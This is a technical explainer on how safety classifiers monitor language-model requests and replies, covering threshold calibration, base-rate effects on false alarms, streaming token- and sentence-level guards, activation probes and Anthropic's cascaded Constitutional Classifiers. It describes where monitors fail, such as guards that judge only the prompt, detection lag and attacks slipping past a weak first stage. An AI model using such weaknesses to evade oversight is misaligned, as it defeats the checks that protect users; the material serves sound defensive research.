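The gap on replies is largest when false alarms have to stay low. A model that reasons before giving its verdict usually produces scores near 0 or 1. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged 10.1% of safe replies by default. Lowering that rate to 5% required raising the threshold into the cluster of scores near 1, where true and false flags are hard to separate.

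Reflection built both the winning classifier and the test, and the test favours a model trained on the exact policy used to label it. The labels also depend partly on the judgement of language models. At the 5% limit, gpt-oss-safeguard caught more of the requests about chemical weapons and cyberattacks than the fixed classifier did.

Ovalle and colleagues removed items from public test sets when the labels clashed with their policy. On the remaining requests, the general-purpose model GLM-5.3-Flash, which read the policy from its prompt, matched Iris, with an average F1 of 94.2 against 94.1. GLM had helped decide which items to remove, which probably raised its score. Even so, reading a policy at run time doesn't seem to make a classifier inaccurate. On Reflection's own test, though, GLM needed ten times as much compute as Iris.

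Written reasoning also takes time. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two guards with eight billion parameters each and reports that the one that writes out its reasoning takes 792 milliseconds per check, while the one that reasons internally takes 57 and is slightly more accurate. A delay of 0.8 seconds matters little when a team reviews yesterday's logs, but it is too long for a check after every few words of a streaming reply. More expensive models aren't reliably more accurate either. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of models that apply a policy from the prompt, the most accurate model cost far more than several that scored nearly as well.

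OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning in some launches. To reduce this, the company runs small, fast classifiers over everything in areas such as biology and sends only the relevant cases to Safety Reasoner. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A model that reads its policy at run time is suited to rules that are new, change often, or have few examples. For a settled rule applied to millions of replies, a trained classifier is usually the better choice.

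### Calibrating the threshold

Calibrating a threshold means choosing it so that the classifier flags a fixed share of ordinary text. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat in the tests that led to the 2026 successor.

To get a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, the developer can score 10,000 chats and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that ten chats are flagged. This method needs no examples of harm. It counts every flagged chat as a false alarm, which is roughly right as long as very few of the chats are harmful.

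Ten flags are a small sample, and the true rate behind them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. A strict guarantee is much looser. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that if a developer calibrates on *m* independent safe texts with a target rate *q*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

true false alarm rate ≤ *q* + √( ln(2/*δ*) / (2*m*) )

For 10,000 texts and *δ* = 0.05, the added term is about 1.4 percentage points. A threshold set for a rate of 0.1% is then guaranteed only to keep the rate below about 1.5%. The bound is loose because it must hold for every possible threshold at once.

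If a classifier's scores are whole numbers, there may be no threshold that exactly meets the target false positive rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes language models prompted to rate harmfulness from 0 to 100. A target of 1% allowed 38 flags among 3,846 harmless records, but one of these models, Kimi K3, flagged only 23. Many records shared the same score, so lowering the threshold by one point could flag a whole group of them and exceed the limit.

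A threshold's false alarm rate also depends on the traffic. The 2025 classifiers raised few false alarms on ordinary chats but many on specialist chemistry questions. A developer who copies a threshold from a paper may therefore get a different false alarm rate than the paper reports. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

Setting a threshold to achieve a chosen false alarm rate doesn't fix the share of harmful requests a classifier misses. At a single threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of Karne's requests when they were worded bluntly and 15% when they were worded indirectly. Even with the threshold loosened to allow 10% false alarms, the four text guards missed on average over a third of the requests that the guarded model refused when blunt but answered when softened. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found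 that a single calibrated threshold is a simple and effective way to stop a model in real time, but that it works only as well as the underlying score.

"Calibration" can also mean whether a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time, the sense discussed with OpenAI's moderation scores. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant *T* and converts back. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The method cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

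Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a threshold recalibrated afterwards flags the same texts. It helps people who want to read a score as a probability. But about half of the items in Hu's test were harmful. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful in use, a score that means a 95% chance of harm on such a test means about a 0.2% chance in use, assuming the harmful and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the test.

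### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Anthropic reports the 0.05% rate for its 2026 system on real traffic, and the other figures are invented.

- Harmful exchanges flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmful exchanges missed: 100 − 95 = 5
- Harmless exchanges flagged: 999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 500
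- All flags: 95 + 500 = 595

Only 95 of the 595 flags are correct, or 16%. Both error rates are low, but there are 9,999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so even a tiny share of the harmless ones outnumbers all the harm. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives the general formula. If *c* is the catch rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *π* the share of exchanges that are harmful, then

share of flags that are correct = *cπ* / (*cπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

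Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Correct flags | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| The classifier catches all harm | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| 1,000 harmful exchanges, not 100 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 10 harmful exchanges, not 100 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| False alarm rate of 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2% |
| False alarm rate of 0.005% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

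The share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false alarm rate and on how rare harmful outputs are. Of these two, a developer controls only the false alarm rate. Catching a larger fraction of harmful outputs barely changes the share.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses the term "base-rate fallacy" for failing to account for how rare harmful text is. Standard tests encourage this mistake because they often contain as much harmful text as harmless. In one test in *Unknown Unknowns*, half of the items were bad. GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the bad items, and 82% of its flags were correct. By the formula, only about 19% of its flags would be correct if 5% of the items were bad.

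*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect for a detector of attacks on AI agents. Given one attacked run and one unattacked run, the detector scored the attacked one higher 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs were attacked, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, and if only 0.1% were attacked, it would raise about 250. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts were correct when the harmless runs were ordinary, compared with 3.9% when the harmless runs looked suspicious.

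The severity of the automatic action should depend on how it affects the 500 harmless exchanges. Stopping every flagged reply interrupts about five harmless replies for each harmful one. That is reasonable if the harmful reply would have helped someone make a nerve agent and the other users lose only an answer, but not if the harmful reply would have been an insult. Suspending the account behind each flag would be hard to defend in either case, since about five in six of the suspended people would have done nothing wrong.

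Developers can use milder actions when the evidence is weaker. The moderation service tested in *SITO* (2026) can recommend recording a message, sending it to a moderator or blocking it. Developers can also give the 595 flagged exchanges a second, more careful check. If this check also catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 25 harmless exchanges remain, so 78% of the final flags are correct. The second check can be useful even with a false alarm rate a hundred times higher than the first, because harmful exchanges are no longer rare among those it reviews.

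This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is optimistic. Of the 21 pairs of monitors that Karne tested, 15 missed the same harmful requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. False alarms probably overlap as well, since a harmless question full of chemical names can trigger both checks.

A single flag is even weaker evidence about a person than about an exchange. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who has 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Sharma and colleagues suggest investigating users who trigger repeated flags. If errors were independent, a harmless user would have only about one chance in 90,000 of two or more flags in ten exchanges at that rate. But a chemist who asked ten questions as hard as those in GPQA would have had about a 78% chance of two or more flags with the 2025 classifiers.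 Repeated flags are a good reason for a person to look at the account, but they don't justify closing it automatically.

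## Judging a reply while it is being written

A reply that starts "To open this lock without the key, you first need" may go on to recommend a locksmith or to explain how to pick the lock. A classifier that checks a reply while the model is writing it has to score fragments like this one, but most classifiers were trained only on finished replies.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how judging unfinished replies affects a classifier's errors. They trained ordinary classifiers on finished replies, then tested each on whole replies and on fragments that grew by one token at a time. They also trained a classifier for fragments, the Streaming Content Monitor. Each cell gives the share of harmless replies flagged, then the share of harmful replies missed.

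| Parameters | Ordinary classifier, whole replies | Ordinary classifier, fragments | Streaming Content Monitor, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% / 5.5% | 12.4% / 9.4% | 3.9% / 4.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% / 1.7% | 20.8% / 1.3% | 2.1% / 2.0% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% / 7.7% | 36.8% / 1.6% | 2.3% / 2.8% |

On fragments, the largest ordinary classifier flagged more than a third of the harmless replies but missed fewer harmful ones than it did on complete replies, so the loss in performance came mostly from false alarms. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the gap between training and use, since the classifier treats each fragment as a complete text. Repetition probably contributes too, because a reply of several hundred tokens gives the classifier several hundred chances to make a mistake.

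### Stopping after *k* flagged tokens

To train the monitor, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompt-reply pairs with a label on every word. They first tried asking a strong language model to point out the harmful words, and then comparing an uncensored model with its safety-trained version, but neither method gave sensible labels. Instead, they had a language model label each sentence and counted every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. In "Put on an old shirt and mix bleach with ammonia", this rule would correctly label "bleach" as harmful, but it would also label "shirt" as harmful.

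During training the monitor has two scorers, one for each token and one for the whole reply. If *r* is the score of the whole reply and *m* is the highest score of any token in it, the training adds a penalty of

−log(1 − *r* + *rm*)

The penalty is large when the reply as a whole looks harmful but no single token does. If the whole-reply score *r* is 0.9 and the highest token score *m* is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If *m* rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The penalty pushes the token scorer to use what the whole-reply scorer has learned about how replies turn out. The developers remove the whole-reply scorer after training. Without the penalty, the average F1 score of the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor dropped from 97.9 to 92.5.

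The monitor stops a reply at the first token *i* for which

(number of tokens *j* ≤ *i* with score *c<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *θ*) ≥ *k*

where *θ* is the threshold for a single token. The flagged tokens need not be next to each other. Raising *k* from 1 increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98%, and reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a small *k* for a children's filter and a larger one for customer service, where interruptions annoy people.

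The monitor caught harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of the text and over 80% within the first 30%. These savings apply only to harmful replies, since a harmless reply has to be checked to its last token in case harm appears later.

### Tokens, sentences and whole replies

A developer can also use a guard model built for finished replies to check a reply as it is being written, by giving the guard the whole text so far at short intervals. This takes a lot of computation. With a check every 32 tokens, a reply of 1,024 tokens needs 32 checks, and the guard processes 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens, over 16 times the length of the reply.

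Qwen3Guard's streaming version reads each token once and keeps its internal state for the next one, so the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its F1 score as about two points lower than that of the version that reads finished replies. The streaming version flags a reply only after two flagged tokens in a row, so that a single stray high score doesn't stop the reply. In nearly 86% of 813 test replies, the first flagged token fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the guard caught the harm within 128 tokens in only about 67% of them.

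In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check a reply after each sentence. They argue that a single token carries too little meaning to judge, and that waiting for the whole reply is too late. They trained their guard on 62,000 full and partial conversations. To make the partial ones, they cut harmful replies most often around the sentence where the harm first appears. They count any piece of text that ends at punctuation as a sentence. These pieces have about ten tokens each, so many are shorter than ordinary sentences.

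They compared guards on five test sets. These are the averages:

| Guard | Designed to judge | Harmful replies caught within two sentences | Harmless replies flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Finished replies | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | Finished replies | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion | Tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| SentGuard, 4 billion | Sentences | 90.5% | 7.4% |

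SentGuard and the two guards designed for finished replies perform almost equally on them, with average F1 scores between 88.3 and 88.7. A developer choosing by that score would miss that one of the three interrupts three times as many harmless streams as another.

One of the five test sets came from the same process as SentGuard's training data. On the other four, SentGuard catches 91% of harmful replies within two sentences and flags 8.1% of harmless ones. The streaming Qwen3Guard catches 78% and flags 8.5%, and the version for finished replies catches 84% and flags 11.8%. The advantage of checking sentences is smaller than on all five sets, but it remains.

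Much of the early detection comes from training on partial conversations. On the WildGuard test set, Yu and colleagues' guard caught 61% of harmful replies within two sentences when it was trained only on full conversations, and 89% when partial ones were added. They don't give the false alarm rate for the first version, so part of the gain may come from the guard flagging all replies more readily, including harmless ones.

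Checking sentence by sentence also lets each check run while the model keeps writing. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, while a model generating 160 tokens a second takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next ten tokens. At that speed or slower, the user waits only for the final check. If the model paused for every check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds to an average reply of 16 pieces.

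### Guards that ignore the answer

A guard can get a respectable score on streamed replies while making little use of the replies themselves. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this in their own system, a small open guard from Astroware AI that scores every token. They wrote two replies to each of 332 prompts. One reply turned harmful partway through, and the other covered the same topic but stayed harmless. Because both replies had the same prompt, the guard could distinguish them only by their content.

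After ordinary training, the guard flagged both replies in 45.8% of the pairs of harmful and harmless replies, and neither in 40.4%. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9%, and never only the harmless one. A guard that classified replies inaccurately would sometimes flag only the harmless reply. Lenin and colleagues conclude that this guard was instead classifying the prompt. On the harmful replies, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

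The training data made this behavior easy to learn. Of 144,721 harmful replies, only 2.2% contained any harmless text before the harm. In nearly all the others, every token had the same label, and the guard could often predict that label from the prompt before the reply started.

To correct the habit, Lenin and colleagues wrote 106,043 new replies. They paired each harmless reply with a harmful one to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful replies began with harmless text. They wrote the harmless and harmful parts of these replies separately, so they knew exactly where the harm started, whereas the Qwen team had to estimate it. In training, they gave extra weight to the 16 tokens on either side of that point.

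Two failed attempts show how easily a guard can learn another shortcut. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding harmful twins, the guard's false alarm rate halved, but the share of harm it caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. In the other attempt, different models wrote the harmless and harmful twins. The guard then got 88% of held-out pairs right, but its F1 score on public tests rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers suspect that it had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

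The released guard averages the weights of the original version and the corrected one. It stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The single-token rule lets it catch a harmful answer only one token long, which a rule that needs several tokens in a row would miss. The average F1 score on six public test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The guard has 0.8 billion parameters and matches Qwen3Guard models that are five to ten times its size and read the finished reply.

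The guard is still far from reliable. Across the six test sets, it flagged 14.3% of harmless replies and missed 19.5% of harmful ones. These results may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers designed the new training data partly around its mistakes on the same six sets, although they screened out copies of the test items. Averaging the weights also partly undid the correction. In an earlier round of the work, the corrected version detected 72.6% of the harm that began partway through a reply, while the average of the two versions detected 47.6%. The average had the higher F1 score, however, at 81.0 against 76.3. The researchers attribute this to the corrected version's scores being closer together, which makes it harder for any single threshold to separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

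The same problem could affect other results. In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful replies answer harmful prompts, and 10,154 of the 16,245 harmless replies answer harmless ones. A classifier that judged every prompt perfectly and never read a reply would be right 78.5% of the time. The Streaming Content Monitor does much better than that, so it must be using the replies. But an uncensored model wrote about 40% of the harmful replies originally collected and none of the harmless ones, so the monitor may have learned to recognize that model's style as well as harm. Early detection by itself is also weak evidence that a guard is judging the reply. *PGuard* (2026) reports that 86.3% of the harmful replies its guard caught were flagged within the first 10% of tokens, but a guard that judged only the prompt would flag replies just as early.

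### Forecasting harm from the first tokens

Some researchers try to predict whether a reply will be harmful before the model has written any harmful text. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for jailbreaks in the probabilities of the first few tokens. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's activations immediately after the first token. It selects the activations that best separate harmful replies from harmless ones, then averages those that rise and fall together. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces 92,160 numbers to 648, which a small classifier uses to predict whether the whole reply will be harmful.

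On five test sets, ForeSight's F1 scores for Llama's replies ranged from 64 to 79. Llama Guard 3, which read the prompt and the first ten tokens, scored between 45 and 60. The activations seem to contain information that the first ten tokens don't. However, when the researchers trained ForeSight on one set and tested it on the other four, its average fell to between 42 and 59. A developer can't choose what users will ask, so these lower figures are probably a better guide to how ForeSight would perform in deployment.

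Some of the results rest on very few harmful replies. For the model Qwen3-8B, ForeSight has an F1 score of 83 on the HarmEval set. The published scores are consistent with a test of 94 replies with one harmful reply, which ForeSight caught while raising one false alarm. On another set, the scores are consistent with 103 replies, three of them harmful, of which ForeSight caught one.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, forecast the probability that a reply will be harmful, rather than a yes or no. They stop a model after a few tokens, let it finish the reply 16 times, and count how many of the replies are harmful. If 12 are, the correct forecast is 0.75. ProbGuard learns to predict this number without generating the replies. Its input is the prompt and, for each token so far, the model's 50 most likely choices and their probabilities. It can therefore distinguish a reply that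 began with "Sure" when "Sorry" was almost as likely from one where "Sure" was nearly certain. The method doesn't need the model's activations, so the same guard can work with different models.

Sixteen samples give only a rough target. If the true chance of harm is one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, so a count anywhere from 4 to 12 would be unsurprising. This matters less in practice because most openings lead to harm either almost always or almost never. Using 16 samples instead of 128 changed the decision in 3.6% of cases.

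Huang and colleagues then attacked Qwen3-8B with six kinds of jailbreak. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time on one set of requests and 37.8% on another. With ProbGuard checking after ten tokens, the rates fell to 0.8% and 0.7%. They were 3.7% and 1.2% with Llama Guard 3, and 16.7% and 2.2% with the streaming Qwen3Guard. But every request in these tests was harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would have got a perfect score. The comparison also disadvantages the streaming Qwen3Guard, because its training labels count harmless opening words as safe even when harm is likely to follow.

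If 8 of 16 continuations of a partial reply are harmful, stopping the reply is a mistake half the time, and training a better forecaster can't change that. The user sees a harmless opening cut short, and a later reviewer finds nothing wrong in the text.

### How false alarms add up over a reply

The earlier example of one wrong flag in 10,000 tokens follows a general formula. If each of *n* checks on a harmless reply errs independently with probability *e*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

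1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When the result is small, it is close to *ne*. For a reply of 2,000 tokens and one error in 100,000 checks:

| When the system checks | Checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| After every token | 2,000 | 1.98% |
| After every sentence of 20 tokens | 100 | 0.10% |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 0.001% |

To keep false alarms to 0.1% of such replies, a classifier that checks every token could raise only one false alarm in two million checks. One that checks every sentence could raise one in 100,000. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) explains that the family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in a fixed set of tests.

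In practice, errors at neighbouring checks are correlated, because the checks read almost the same text. If an unusual chemical name causes an error after token 500, it will probably cause another after token 501. *PGuard* found long runs of high scores in the replies that its guard flagged. Even in versions that didn't smooth the scores, 60 to 69% of these replies had a run of at least 50 tokens above the threshold. Many of those flags were presumably correct, but the runs show how strongly each score resembles the next.

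If wrong flags come in runs of 50 tokens, the same error rate of one in 100,000 produces an average of 2,000 / 100,000 / 50 = 0.0004 runs per 2,000-token reply, so about 0.04% of replies have a false alarm, rather than 2%. If every check has the same error rate *e*, the chance of a false alarm in *n* checks lies between *e* and *ne*, whatever the pattern of errors.

Which stopping rule works also depends on whether the classifier's errors are scattered or come in runs. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one token in 1,000, independently, and a harmless reply has 5,000 tokens. The reply will have five wrong flags on average, so a rule that stops after five flags anywhere in the text would stop 56% of such replies. A rule that needs two flags in a row would stop only about 0.5%. But if the errors come in runs of 50, two flags in a row are as likely as one, and the second rule gives almost no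 protection against stopping harmless replies.

A developer can avoid guessing how errors cluster by setting the threshold on whole replies. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) proves that this works for a detector of AI-generated video, and the argument carries over to text. The calibration is the same as for finished replies, except that it uses the highest score in each reply. If ten of 10,000 harmless replies peak above the threshold, the system will stop about 0.1% of similar replies. The guarantee depends on the replies having similar lengths, because a longer reply has more chances to produce a high score.

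### How much text the user sees before a stop

Fewer checks mean fewer false alarms, but they also let more text through. Let *d* be the number of tokens between the start of the harm and the token that triggers the flag. Let *L* be the lag in seconds between the model writing that token and the stream stopping, and *v* the speed of the model in tokens per second. If the system shows text as soon as it exists, the user sees

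exposed tokens = *d* + *Lv*

With a delay of 16 tokens, a lag of half a second and a speed of 80 tokens a second, this is 16 + 0.5 × 80 = 56 tokens, or about 42 English words.

| Delay (tokens) | Lag (seconds) | Speed (tokens per second) | Exposed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 80 | 56 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 80 | 24 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 20 | 26 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 320 | 176 |

In this example, even a perfect classifier, which flags the first harmful token, exposes 40 tokens. Cutting the lag to a tenth of a second helps more than perfecting the classifier. As models get faster, the lag matters more relative to the classifier's accuracy.

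Whether 56 tokens are too many depends on the harm. A long synthesis route would be cut off near its beginning, but "mix bleach with ammonia" is only a few tokens long and would reach the user complete. To show the user none of the harmful text, the system must either delay showing text or flag the reply *Lv* tokens (40 here) before the harm starts. HaloGuard's original version flagged harmful replies about 40 tokens early by judging the prompt, but it also flagged many of the harmless twins.

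The lag can also grow during a reply. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 replies at once. Each step takes 23.7 milliseconds and checks one token from each reply, so HaloGuard gets through any single reply at about 42 tokens a second. If a model writes 80 tokens a second, HaloGuard would fall another 38 tokens behind every second, unless it checked several waiting tokens in one step.

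## Reading the whole exchange and the model's internal state

A separate guard model repeats work the main model has already done, because it reads the same request and reply from the start. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, joins the classifier more closely to the model in three ways. The classifier reads the request along with the reply, part of it reads the model's activations, and a check that uses little compute decides when to run one that uses more. Anthropic's researchers introduced these changes over a series of systems and had people attack each system, which provides some evidence of how much the changes helped.

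### Showing the classifier the request

In Anthropic's 2025 design, the output classifier read the reply without the request. Such output-only checks missed some harm because a reply can look harmless by itself but be harmful as an answer to a particular request. "Yes, you can safely double that" is fine if the user asked about the sugar in a cake, but not if they asked about a child's dose of painkillers.

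An exchange classifier evaluates the reply together with the request that prompted it. Anthropic's version first scores the request alone, then processes the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates them, taking the request into account. It reuses its earlier computation, so each batch requires new computation only for the new tokens. The researchers found that their input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, could evaluate the whole exchange without special training. The system used 50% more computation than its predecessor because the predecessor had used a smaller model to check replies.

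Because an exchange classifier sees the request, it could learn to judge only the request, as HaloGuard did. Attack tests wouldn't reveal this flaw, since nearly every request in them is harmful.

### Running the costly check only when needed

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study from 2025, give the cost per exchange as

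*C* = *C*<sub>1</sub> + *f C*<sub>2</sub>

where *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total.

The first stage of the first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Escalating fewer exchanges would therefore save little, and any large saving has to come from a first stage that uses less compute.

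A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt anyone, so its threshold can be low. Anthropic set it to catch the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test sets. However, an attack that the weaker first-stage classifier passes as harmless never reaches the stronger second-stage classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues observed that a cascade can be more accurate on a fixed test set than its second stage alone. They attribute this to the two classifiers making different mistakes. With a low enough first threshold, the first classifier, which uses less compute, clears many harmless cases that the second would have flagged, while clearing few harmful ones. They warn that the gain may disappear when people deliberately attack the first stage.

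### How a probe computes a score

A probe can be far cheaper than any separate classifier because the main model has already computed its input. At each token *t*, a linear probe multiplies every activation it reads by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z<sub>t</sub>* = *W* · *ψ<sub>t</sub>* + *b*

*p<sub>t</sub>* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z<sub>t</sub>*</sup>)

Here *ψ<sub>t</sub>* is the list of activations, *W* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The second line converts the score *z<sub>t</sub>* into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −4 means 1.8%.

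Anthropic's probe uses the activations of every layer. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, *ψ<sub>t</sub>* has 188,416 numbers. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

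Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so during training the researchers average the last *M* scores:

z̄<sub>*t*</sub> = (*z<sub>t</sub>* + *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*t*−*M*+1</sub>) / *M*

In tests, averaging the probe's scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 10. Without averaging, that one token would put the probability of harm at almost 100%. The average score is −3.1, which gives a probability of about 4%. Averaging also delays detection. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 when the harm starts, the average takes eight tokens to climb to 0, so a streaming user sees more harmful text.

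In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window:

*e<sub>t</sub>* = *αz<sub>t</sub>* + (1 − *α*)*e*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

This gives recent tokens the most weight and requires the system to remember only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Training on one label per exchange

The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose one harmless training example and one harmful one both begin "To open this lock without the key, you first need". Ordinary training penalises errors at every token equally, so it pushes the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although the opening is harmless in both.

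The Qwen team dealt with this problem by estimating a label for each token. Anthropic instead changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, by weighting the tokens:

loss = Σ *w<sub>t</sub>* · ℓ(*y*, z̄<sub>*t*</sub>)

*w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(z̄<sub>*t*</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(z̄<sub>*s*</sub>/*τ*)

Here *y* is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, −log *p* if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. The weights add up to 1, and the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful get nearly all of the weight. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on those tokens, and Anthropic used *τ* = 1.

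Suppose an exchange has only three averaged scores, −4, −4 and 2:

| Score | Probability of harm | Weight | Penalty if harmful | Penalty if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 99.5% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.15, compared with 2.72 for a plain average. Low scores at the start add almost nothing to the weighted loss, provided the probe detects the harm later. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.12, compared with 0.72 for a plain average, because the weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm. That suits streaming, where a single flag can end the reply.

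The probe is therefore trained for a different goal than ProbGuard, which should give 50% to an opening that leads to harm half the time. Anthropic's loss lets the probe give such an opening a low score and raise the score only once the text looks harmful.

The researchers tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Probes that used both averaging and weighting worked best, and those that used neither worked worst. Reading every layer also helped. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two systems flagged ordinary conversations equally often, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which scientists would notice.

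### Reusing whole layers of the model

Probes are the cheapest way to reuse the main model's computation, but a developer can also reuse most of the network and retrain only its end. Cunningham and colleagues copied the last layer of a large Claude model, trained the copy to classify prompts about biological weapons, and left the original layer in place to write replies. The classifier can then change without affecting what the model writes. (Methods that change the model's own weights belong to a later section.)

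The researchers compared this design with probes and with separate classifiers of several sizes. Anthropic keeps confidential how much computation each method actually uses, so the figures here are the study's illustrative ones, given as a share of the main model's computation.

| Method | Added cost | Performance on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
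| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe that reads the end of an added question about harm | 3% | Close to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier costing 25% |

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The large model's earlier layers already seem to extract most of the useful information. The retrained versions also did better on unfamiliar attacks than expected from their results on data resembling the training set.

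Using either the single retrained layer or the moving-average probe as the first stage of a cascade cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But the test attacks came from people who were trying to beat other classifiers and didn't know about these two. The study also covered only requests, because they contain most of the tokens that Anthropic's systems process. It didn't show whether a probe would withstand attacks aimed at it or work on replies.

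### Anthropic's combined system

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests both. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. If the classifier gives −5 instead, the final score is −0.60. The classifier can therefore outweigh a probe score that indicates harm, but only with a strongly negative score, which means high confidence that the exchange is harmless.

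Averaging helps most when the two scores are wrong on different exchanges. The probe's scores matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than another text classifier's did, although all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more of the test attacks than combining two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test set, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

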